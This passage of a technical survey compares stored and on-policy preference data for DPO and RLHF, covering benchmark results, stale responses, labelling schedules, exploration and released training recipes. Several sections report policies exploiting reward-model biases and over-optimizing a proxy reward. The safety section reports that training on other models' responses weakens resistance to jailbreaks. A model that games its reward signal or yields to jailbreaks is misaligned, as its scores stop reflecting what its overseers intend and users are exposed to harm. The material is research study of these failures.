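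The team trained each model for two rounds, in every combination of stored and on-policy pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
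| On-policy, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones, while Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the stored ones. But after one round on stored pairs, Zephyr improved by 12.5 points with its own new responses and by only 3.0 with another round of stored ones. Two rounds on its own responses left Zephyr 14 points behind the version that trained on stored pairs first and its own responses second.

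Phi-2 did slightly worse when trained on its own responses, but its results are weaker evidence. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone can be about 0.8 percentage points at a win rate near 5%, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

Part of Zephyr's first gain may come from learning to give fuller answers. When asked to fill in a missing word describing a dress, the starting model replied only "Red". Training on stored pairs made its responses 2.3 times as long on average, while training on its own responses made them 1.6 times as long. The benchmark corrects for the judge's bias toward length, but some questions need longer answers, and a model that rarely writes them gives few answers that the judge would prefer.

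### Diversity, quality and the two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain the results with two stages of training. In the first, "preference injection", the model has learned too little about the judge's preferences and needs diverse responses. In the second, "preference fine-tuning", the model already writes fairly good responses and benefits more from high-quality ones. On this account, Llama was in the second stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the first, and Zephyr moved to the second after training on stored pairs.

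They tested the account by training Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written both responses. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but less diverse and of higher quality than the stored ones. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.8% of the time, after correcting for length.

| Who wrote the responses | Gain from Zephyr's starting point | Gain after a round on stored pairs |
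|---|---|---|
| Several models (stored pairs) | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

Llama's responses, like Zephyr's own, helped Zephyr more in the second round than in the first, so the reversal can't depend only on whether the responses were on-policy. Response quality doesn't fully explain the results either. In the second round, training on Zephyr's own responses beat training on Llama's by 4.0 points, even though Llama's responses were probably still better, with a win rate of 24.6% to Zephyr's 20.8%. On-policy responses seem to have had a separate advantage once Zephyr was good enough to use them.

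The evidence for diversity is less clear. The paper measures it by the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives the chosen and rejected responses, which captures differences within a pair but not variety across the dataset. The stored pairs were also selected differently. Each contained the best of four responses by GPT-4's scores, while the on-policy pairs contained two random samples. Isolating the effect of diversity would require datasets with the same quality and selection rule.

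The small gain from a second round of stored pairs also has a simpler explanation, since that round apparently reused the first round's pairs and models usually learn less from repeated data. Repetition can't explain why Zephyr gained more than twice as much from its own responses after training on stored pairs, so that result is the best evidence for the two-stage account.

The account might also explain an earlier failure, in which Tang and colleagues' offline policies barely improved when a much stronger policy had written both responses in each pair. Those pairs resemble the Llama pairs in the table, which were good but not diverse and did little to improve a model at the beginning of training.

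### A test for choosing the next source

Sun and colleagues turned the account into a test that a developer can run before each round:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Have the judge compare each of them with each of the two stored responses, for a total of four comparisons.
3. Train on the model's own responses if they win more than half of all comparisons, and on the stored ones otherwise.

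The reasoning starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, whose probabilities match the true judge's preferences:

$$P^*(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

Nobody can compute $\pi_G$ directly, but a developer can check how often a model ranks two responses in the same order as the judge. Models nearly always give their own responses a higher probability than the stored ones. If we assume they always do, the model agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the model's response, so the developer only has to count those wins. The team estimates that running the test on 2,000 prompts uses about 3% of the resources needed for one pass of training.

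They added two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, and calculated the share of comparisons that each model's own responses won. (The paper prints the formula for the stored responses' share, but its algorithm and results fit this version.)

| Model | At the start | After stored pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Zephyr | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
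| Phi-2 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The test picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases. The two sources finished within two points of each other in eight of the 15, which makes the result less impressive. The test was right in six of the other seven.

The test's one wrong prediction depended on the choice of judge. After Zephyr had trained for a round on its own responses, PairRM preferred its responses in 58% of comparisons, so the test favoured more on-policy data. Stored pairs then produced a larger gain, 8.5 points compared with 5.5 for on-policy data. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger judge that also judges AlpacaEval 2, had preferred Zephyr's responses in only 46% of comparisons, so the test would have correctly favoured stored pairs if it had used GPT-4 Turbo.

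A weak judge could also exaggerate the disadvantage of on-policy data for weak models. PairRM compared two samples from the same model, which are often similar and therefore harder to label correctly. The experiments did not vary the judge, so they can't show how much of Phi-2's or Zephyr's poor first-round results came from bad labels.

With SLiC, another loss for preference pairs, the results were similar, with one exception. When Llama was trained first on stored pairs and then on its own responses, the order indicated by the test, its win rate dropped from 28.9% to 12.7%. The same order worked well with DPO.

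The experiments support checking whether the model or the stored data has the better responses, but they don't establish two distinct stages. With DPO, on-policy data won only for Llama and one Zephyr checkpoint. The test also leaves out diversity. It implies that the starting Zephyr model should have gained more from Llama's better responses than from its own, but the two gains were almost identical. Sun and colleagues call the two-stage account a simplification and suggest that gradually changing the mix of data may work better than a sudden switch.

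### Better chosen responses and small mixtures

If stored responses help because they are better than the model's own, improving the chosen responses should matter most. Pan and colleagues' results on best-and-worst pairs were consistent with this, and they also tested it by separating the quality of the chosen response from the gap between the two responses. They started from a supervised version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored the responses with a reward model and averaged the results of three training runs.

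| Change to the pairs | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, similar large gap | 24.3% to 33.0% |
| Better chosen responses, similar small gap | 21.3% to 28.4% |
| Same high-quality chosen responses, gap widened from 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6% to 33.0% |
| Same chosen responses in another set, gap widened from 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4% to 29.2% |

Improving the chosen responses added 7 to 9 points, while widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added about one. If a developer's model writes poor responses, pairing them with even worse rejected responses won't fix the problem.

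The paper also derives what DPO converges to without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

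DPO raises the probability of whatever is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, their distribution $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The two cancel, leaving $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses, so training can at best reproduce the chosen responses.

A dataset can also combine stored and on-policy responses. Pan and colleagues tested mixing small shares of on-policy data with good and poor stored responses.

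| On-policy share | Good chosen responses | Poor chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 27.7% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 27.4% |

These are again length-controlled win rates. A 10% share helped both datasets but added more to the good one, and doubling the share brought no further gain. The best result from stored data alone was 36.5%, from pairing the best stored response with the worst. This is higher than the starting figure of 34.5%, so the gain over stored data is closer to three points than five. With good chosen responses, accuracy on GSM8K also rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, while the TruthfulQA score fell from 58.6% to 56.7%.

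The paper describes the new responses as rejected ones. If so, the improvement came even though the chosen responses were no better, which doesn't fit easily with the paper's conclusion that rejected responses matter little. Perhaps a model benefits from training on some of its own mistakes, even if the exact quality of rejected responses is less important. The team didn't try shares of on-policy data above 20%, because earlier work had reported unstable training when such data dominated.

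Another reason to mix sources is that the better source can depend on the task. In the *SIMPLEMIX* experiments described earlier, a model's own responses worked better for mathematics and coding, while other models' responses worked better for creative writing and recommendations. A developer training a general assistant could choose the source for each type of prompt.

### Another model's responses in seven languages

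*CroCo* extended the comparison beyond English. The researchers translated 20,000 prompts into six other European languages and had a model write 64 responses to each. A reward model trained on English preferences scored the responses. Each pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, as in Xiao and colleagues' work.

EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points from the responses of aya-3B, a smaller model. The difference was small in the results by language when the team trained on all seven languages together. The figures are changes in the average score on EuroEval, a collection of language and knowledge tests.

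| Language | EuroLLM-9B's own responses | aya-3B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

The model's own responses did better in five languages, but the average gains were only 0.4 and 0.2 points. Training on one language at a time produced a clearer difference in Italian, where EuroLLM-9B gained 3.6 points with its own responses and lost 0.5 points with aya-3B's responses.

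*CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses, but the sampling settings also differed, and the quality of the responses probably did too. EuroLLM-9B wrote its responses at a temperature of 0.7 and aya-3B at 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most probable words. Many of aya-3B's 64 responses were probably very similar, so there would have been less to learn from each pair. A better test would have used a larger model's responses sampled at the same temperature.

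The researchers also tried generating new responses during training, in Danish and with 16 samples per prompt. Offline DPO improved by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They suspect that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases, but call the result only suggestive because it covers one language and fewer samples. They also cite Pan and colleagues' proof that online DPO resembles supervised fine-tuning, but that proof applies only when the chosen responses stay fixed. The Danish experiment instead selected both the chosen and rejected responses by scoring new ones from the policy.

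### Safety training

Using a stronger model's answers as the chosen responses may improve a model's general ability but make it less safe. *More is Less* (2025) compared safety training on a model's own responses with training on pairs that included responses from people or other models. Models trained on their own responses were consistently better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Models trained with a stronger model's response always marked as chosen were especially bad at resisting them.

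Performance on general tasks barely depended on the source of the responses, so a developer who looked only at ordinary benchmarks could miss the harm to safety. The training loss was also misleading. It fell quickly when an external response was paired with one of the model's own, but the resulting model was less safe. *More is Less* suggests that the models learned superficial differences between the two sources instead of rules about safety.

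Pan and colleagues' formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a stronger model writes every chosen response and the model in training writes every rejected one. The stronger model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the other model refuses 70%. The stronger model uses a particular opening phrase in 90% of its responses, and the other uses it in 10%. If the phrase and the refusals are unrelated, a policy can rank 90% of the pairs correctly from the phrase alone, but only about 63% from the refusals alone, counting ties as half correct. DPO can therefore lower its loss much faster by training the model to use the phrase than by training it to refuse.

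If the model writes both responses and a judge picks the safer one, the phrase is about equally common among the chosen and rejected responses. The policy then can't use it to tell which response won, so it has to learn from the refusals. Pairs that combine a strong model's response with a weak model's have the same problem as the mixed pairs, even if neither model is the one being trained.

This explanation fits the fast drop in the loss, but it doesn't mean that other models' responses are always bad for safety. A judge could compare two responses from the same external model, which would remove the difference in style between them. The model's own responses are also limited, because a model that almost never refuses a certain kind of harmful request will rarely produce a safe response for the judge to choose.

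## Experiments on how often responses, labels and reward models are renewed

Responses, labels and reward models can each be more or less fresh. The policy may have generated a response one update ago or a thousand updates ago. A developer may collect labels in one batch, in two, or throughout training, and a reward model can stay fixed or be trained on every new label. Experiments that vary these intervals often find that the first few renewals help most, although the method that needed the fewest labels renews all three after each batch of 64 comparisons.

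### How old a response can be

In synchronous training, the policy generates a batch of responses, trains on it, and only then generates the next batch. Some of the hardware is idle at each stage, and Lambert notes that a single long answer from a reasoning model can delay the whole batch. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating the next batch while the policy trains on the last one, but every response is then slightly out of date by the time the policy trains on it.

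*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much training on older responses hurts performance on TL;DR. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, acting as the simulated judge, relabelled the stored pairs. The team then trained a 410-million-parameter reward model on these pairs and kept it fixed. A Pythia policy of the same size generated enough responses for $N$ updates at a time, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 64. Every run had 256 updates, so the policy with $N = 64$ generated new responses only four times. The simulated judge provided all its labels before policy training began, so only the age of the responses varied.

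PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose, although $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results. Policies trained on older responses had the same win rate as the others at a given KL divergence, but their KL divergence grew more slowly. PPO's clipping rule may explain the slower growth, because it limits how far the policy can move on any one set of responses.

PPO was the best method at $N = 1$, but at $N = 64$ only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount. Online DPO trains on two responses per prompt and PPO on one, so the team also tested supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses. That method also got worse as $N$ increased, which suggests that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses makes DPO robust.

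This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' shuffled replay, in which shuffling hurt best-of-2 training less than it hurt a contrastive loss, but the two experiments used different data. The shuffled data included responses worth copying from later, better policies. In *Asynchronous RLHF* the old responses always came from an earlier policy, and copying the better of two such responses gives the policy less room to improve.

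Larger policies were also more robust to older responses. The policy with 2.8 billion parameters came close to the best result even with $N = 64$. A larger reward model reduced over-optimization but didn't make the policy more robust to old responses.

### How much time this saves

For their actual asynchronous runs, Noukhovitch and colleagues let responses lag by only one update. They trained Llama 3.1 8B as a chatbot with online DPO, and the synchronous and asynchronous versions both won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. The asynchronous run took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% accuracy in 129 minutes asynchronously, compared with 52.2% in 218 minutes synchronously, a saving of 41%. (The paper describes the two runs as 38% and 68% faster, but the first figure is a reduction in time and the second an increase in speed.)

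If training takes longer than generation, a developer can use spare generating capacity to write more responses. On TL;DR, the team sampled four summaries per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and worst. This roughly doubled the reward gap within each pair, and the policy reached the same win rate in half as many steps. Training was 2.5 times as fast as in the synchronous version, but the policy drifted further from its starting point.

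*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids stale responses. It passes responses to the training process as they become available, so generation and training overlap, but it keeps the data strictly on-policy. This saves time without changing the learning algorithm.

### Later tests with reinforcement learning

Most later studies of stale responses use GRPO or related methods, often on mathematics, and they differ on how much staleness is acceptable. *KnitTrans* (2026) measures staleness as the number of parameter updates between generating a token and training on it. In its comparison of two systems with the same settings, the one whose data were about one update older on average earned less reward. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 1,600 updates with three methods, and accuracy fell for all three as the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to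 16.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that a version of GRPO designed for heavy reuse of old responses was far more tolerant of them. With the total number of updates fixed, results were stable whether the policy made 512 or 2,048 updates between refreshes, and got worse only at 4,096, when it never refreshed its responses. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) similarly reports that its off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code. How old a response can acceptably be therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that DPO could wait 100 updates between refreshes in mathematics.

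Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, explain why old responses can destabilize methods like GRPO. These methods correct for a response's age with importance weights, which cause the same trouble here as with stored pairs. As the policy moves away from the version that wrote the responses, a few of them get enormous weights. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted responses would be as informative as the whole batch:

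$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If 63 responses in a batch of 64 have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 30, the effective sample size is about 4, and that one response largely determines the update. Huang and colleagues reduce the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and subtract from the rewards a baseline chosen to minimize noise. They report stable training on responses up to 128 steps old.

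DPO's loss has no such weights, and a pair's influence on an update can't grow without limit as the policy changes. This may be another reason online DPO tolerated old responses so well.

Making updates faster can also reduce how much the policy learns from each one. *RLAX* (2025), which describes a large-scale training system, raised the permitted staleness from 16 to 32 versions and cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds. In the main experiments, the policy therefore gained more reward per hour. But in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and very few samples, high staleness slowed learning so much that the policy took longer to reach its plateau.

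### How many rounds of labelling?

A developer who uses human raters also needs to know how few rounds of labelling are enough. *BPO* tested this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by dividing a fixed number of labelled pairs into different numbers of rounds. In the two-round test on TL;DR, the starting model wrote the first half of the roughly 10,000 pairs and the partly trained model wrote the second half.

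The method also changes DPO's reference model. In each round, the policy that wrote the responses becomes the new reference, so the penalty restrains the policy from moving away from its latest data instead of from its starting point. These are the win rates against human-written text, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Reference model | Labelling rounds | TL;DR | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
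| Offline DPO | Starting model | 1 | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO | Replaced each round | 2 | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| On-policy DPO | Starting model | Every step | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO | Replaced each round | Every step | 89.5% | 93.5% |

One extra round brought nearly half of the possible gain on TL;DR and about 60% on helpfulness without extra labels, which is encouraging for developers who pay people to compare responses.

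The second round also replaced the reference model, so the gain doesn't come only from fresher pairs. With the starting model as a fixed reference, labelling at every step added 5.2 points on TL;DR, and replacing the reference at every step added another 12.3. On helpfulness, these gains were 8.4 and 2.9 points. A run with two rounds and a fixed reference would show how much the extra round of labelling contributes by itself.

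A moving reference also allows more total drift, since each update restarts the penalty from the current policy. Updating the reference frequently made training unstable, and the team had to train five sets of adapter weights together and merge them afterwards. A fixed reference model that was much better than the starting model did not match the moving one, so the quality of the reference doesn't explain the moving one's advantage.

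The same small reward model labelled the pairs and evaluated the results. The labels were therefore fresh and came from the experiment's ground truth, but the win rates measure only how well each policy did by that model's scores.

### Updating the reward model with every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used many more than two rounds. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 labels. The labels came from a simulated judge, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained by Google on real human feedback. The judge scored both responses and then drew a choice at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels were noisy, as human ones are.

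They compared four training regimes:

| Regime | Responses sent to the judge | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All from the starting model | Fitted once | Trained after all labels are in |
| Periodic | From the latest policy, renewed every 25,600 labels | Refitted to all labels so far | Restarted from the starting model each time |
| Online | Two random responses from the current policy | Updated every 64 labels | Updated every 64 labels |
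| Information-directed exploration | The two current responses whose comparison is most uncertain | Same, with an ensemble added | Updated every 64 labels |

In their "offline" regime, unlike in offline DPO, the policy generates new responses and is trained on the fixed reward model's evaluations of them. All four regimes thus train the policy on fresh responses using a separate reward model. They differ mainly in whether the true judge labels new responses and the reward model is updated as the policy changes. Earlier comparisons rarely isolated these differences.

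In each step of the online regime, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. The judge compares two responses per prompt, and the reward model trains on those 64 labels. The updated reward model then ranks all 16 responses to each prompt. The policy trains on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores, using each pair in both orders. It then writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, for which the judge provides no labels, and trains on the two best and two worst according to the reward model. Each step therefore uses 2,048 responses and only 64 labels, which reduces labelling but requires more computation.

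For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the policy's update is

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $y$ beats $y'$. The KL term keeps the policy near a moving average of its own recent parameters, so the reference point moves here too.

Without the small constant $\epsilon$, which the team calls an affirmative nudge, online training improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided this collapse but gave a worse policy. If $p$ is 0.7, the better response gets a signal of +0.20 and the worse one −0.20 without the nudge. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.05 changes these signals to +0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the better response by more than it lowers the worse one.

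Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge works but do not explain in detail why. If the responses were plain samples from the policy, adding a constant to every signal would have no effect on average. But the team chooses each token from the five most probable ones, so the nudge raises the probability of the kind of text the policy writes under this rule and lowers that of unlikely tokens. It may therefore prevent the problem seen in DPO, where both responses in a pair lose probability to others that nobody has judged.

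### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Information-directed exploration keeps this loop but chooses the comparisons more carefully. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which estimates every reward separately. They share the main network, so they increase the total number of parameters by less than 5%. Each small network combines a trained part with a fixed random part. The random parts differ, so the networks' estimates also tend to differ until training on the labels brings them closer together.

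The 16 responses to each prompt form 120 possible pairs. The algorithm sends the judge the pair for which the members' estimates of $p$ have the highest variance. If half the members estimate $p$ at 90% and half at 10%, the variance is 0.16 and a label would settle the disagreement. If all of them estimate 50%, the variance is zero, because they agree that the responses are equally good, and another label would add little information.

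One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Of the 16 answers, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." The best-and-worst rule described earlier could miss a pair like the second if the reward model gave both answers similar scores.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the offline regime's win rate at 200,000. The method differs from the offline regime in several ways, including continual labelling, the nudge and the choice of pairs, so exploration alone doesn't explain the tenfold reduction in labels. The online and periodic regimes also did much better than the offline one, even though the offline policy trained on fresh responses too. This is strong evidence that fitting a reward model only to the starting model's responses limits training.

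The team's best methods for updating the policy without a reward model did better than the offline regime but much worse than online training with a reward model. The difference may come from the extra responses labelled only by the reward model, although the paper gives few details about how the team tuned the alternatives.

The claim of a thousandfold saving is an extrapolation. The team fitted each regime's win rate after $n$ labels with

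$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants, and projected that a million labels for the new method would match a billion for the offline one. The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so this extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100% as labels accumulate. A 9-billion-parameter model might reach its limits long before that, and then a ratio between the two label counts would mean very little.

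The tenfold result comes from measured data, but the same simulated judge supplied the labels and calculated the win rates. Real raters disagree and make mistakes that no single reward function describes, which could make disagreement within the ensemble a poorer guide. The result is also hard to check outside Google, because the team used internal prompts and says it did not intend to give enough detail for replication.

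### Is deliberate exploration necessary?

The method above uses the ensemble to choose which existing responses to compare. Other methods train the policy to write responses whose quality is uncertain. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that ordinary sampling is inefficient when good responses rarely appear by chance. A few unlucky comparisons can also make the policy stop producing a kind of response before the judge has evaluated enough examples of it.

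Their method, DEPO, represents each pair by a vector $\psi$, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses. It then calculates an uncertainty bonus

$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

where the sum covers all past comparisons and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are constants. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, a difference of length 1 in a direction that no past comparison has covered gets a bonus of 1. After 99 comparisons of that length in the same direction, the bonus falls to 0.1.

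DEPO adds a bonus to the DPO objective, inside a sigmoid function, to raise the probability of sampled responses. If the policy has already pushed a response down to an implied reward of −2, a bonus of 1 nearly doubles the sigmoid's slope, from 0.105 to 0.197, which strengthens the push back up. If the response still has its original probability, the same bonus reduces the slope from 0.25 to 0.197. The bonus therefore mainly helps responses whose probability the policy lowered early in training. The paper reports better results than several competing methods.

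Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that exploration bonuses may be unnecessary. Their algorithm fits a reward model to all labels so far and adopts the best policy for that model, with no bonus added. It then compares one response from this policy with one from the reference policy. Regret, the total shortfall from the best policy, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$, whereas it can grow with $\sqrt{T}$ in standard problems without a KL penalty. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by 10 but $\log T$ by only 1.5.

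The KL penalty makes this possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward function satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a response with 1% probability under the reference policy always keeps at least 0.37%. The policy can therefore still sample it, so later comparisons can correct an early mistake. Kim and colleagues' coverage improvement principle also needs no deliberate exploration.

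However, the bound on regret for greedy sampling contains an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting in DPO. Wu and colleagues ran small simulations with six possible responses and $\beta = 1$. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus, even at this setting, where the extra factor is small.

The two papers also measure success differently. Wu's regret includes the KL penalty, so the target policy hardly ever produces a response that the reference policy makes extremely unlikely, and failing to find one adds almost nothing to the regret. DEPO's regret has no KL penalty and compares the policy with the best one under the true reward, so missing an excellent but unlikely response counts fully toward the regret. A developer who wants modest improvements near the starting model can probably rely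 on greedy sampling, while one who hopes to find new kinds of answers has more reason to explore.

A weakness of DEPO's guarantee is that it assumes the sampled pairs already vary in every direction of the representation space, which is close to assuming that ordinary sampling covers the space well. Choosing informative pairs from the policy's own samples, as in the Google experiment, avoids much of this dispute because it can save labels even if the policy would eventually have learned the same thing without this selection.

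### What retraining the reward model does to over-optimization

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether retraining the reward model on new labels keeps it accurate as the policy changes, or whether the policy finds new mistakes to exploit. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model acted as the simulated judge. The researchers then trained a new small reward model and ran PPO against it.

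In the first round, the policy's true reward dropped below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence when the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model each round. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the true reward narrowed each round, mostly by the third. Some over-optimization remained after four rounds under every variant.

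Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Part of this gain comes from having more data, since the fourth round's reward model had four times as much as the first. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 pairs also did much better than the first one with no more data, so their advantage must come from newer pairs written by later policies. Averaging the old and new reward models, or their scores, gave results similar to using only the newest one, though these combinations did better with larger reward models.

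Results also depended on which model each round started from. The most reliable approach was to restart from the fine-tuned model every round and train it with the improved reward model. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its responses had become less varied, so PPO had few distinct responses to learn from. Starting each round partway between the fine-tuned model and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

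These models were small, with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. The KL penalty was also very weak, at $\beta = 0.0001$, which left the policy unusually free to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Continuing from the latest policy can work under other conditions, as it did in the Google experiment, where the reward model changed after every 64 labels and the nudge prevented collapse. With only a few widely spaced rounds of labelling, restarting is safer, but it requires a full run of policy training each time.

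## What the training recipes of released models show

Developers have built good models with stored preference pairs and with fresh ones. Some of the newest open models sample new responses at every step of DPO, while others train once on responses that other models wrote. These projects use larger models and longer training than most controlled experiments. But developers aim to release a good model within a budget, so they rarely change one thing at a time.

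### Renewed human feedback at Anthropic and Meta

The first large projects kept paying people to compare new responses. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They deployed their latest models to crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained again. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the typical interval between rounds as a week. Anthropic trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing to train the previous one, which was also the safer choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulation.

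Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained on a fixed dataset. The newer model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a second comparison with equal amounts of data and identical settings. Crowdworkers again preferred the model trained on data that included recent models' responses. This is direct evidence that renewing the data helps, but both the responses and the human labels were new, so it doesn't help resolve the same-data puzzle.

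Meta followed a similar schedule for Llama 2 in 2023, starting with 1.5 million public comparisons and keeping them in the training data throughout. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta again collected preferences in successive rounds, but used DPO to train the policy. Outsiders could not easily reproduce the early projects because, as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out, the data, models and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results were not fully accessible.

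### Who writes and labels the pairs now

Developers of open models have mostly replaced human raters with language models, and some don't label individual pairs at all. The table covers the recipes in *Tulu 3* (2024), *Olmo 3* (2025), *Ministral 3* (2026), *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5*, and the recipe for the web-research agent in *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

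| Model | Source of the responses | Judge | New pairs during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Other models and its own starting model | GPT-4o | No |
| OLMo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | None | No |
| Ministral 3 | Current policy | Reward model | Yes |
| OffSeeker | Its own starting model | Language model | No |
| Instella-MoE | Same pairs as OLMo 3 Think | None | No |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Current policy | Qwen3.6-27B | Yes |
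| Apertus 1.5 70B | 24 other models, then the current policy | Qwen3-235B, then Qwen3.6-27B | In the second stage |

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, set the pattern for many later open recipes. Its developers collected responses to 271,000 prompts, partly from models with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them. They paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one, tested several data mixes, and ran DPO once before a final stage of reinforcement learning. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimated that the GPT-4o labels cost about $10,000 and asked how much of this strong supervision was necessary.

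### Delta learning

Geng and colleagues propose that a preference pair can improve a model that already writes better answers than either response in the pair, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some useful way. They call this difference in quality the delta.

They first tested the idea on something they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response.

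| Training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model toward using three headings, as its examples did. DPO trained it to favor more headings, and it ended up turning nearly every word into one. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a danger of relying on stored pairs. A judge of overall quality would have rejected a response with 81 headings, but the stored pairs contained no such response.

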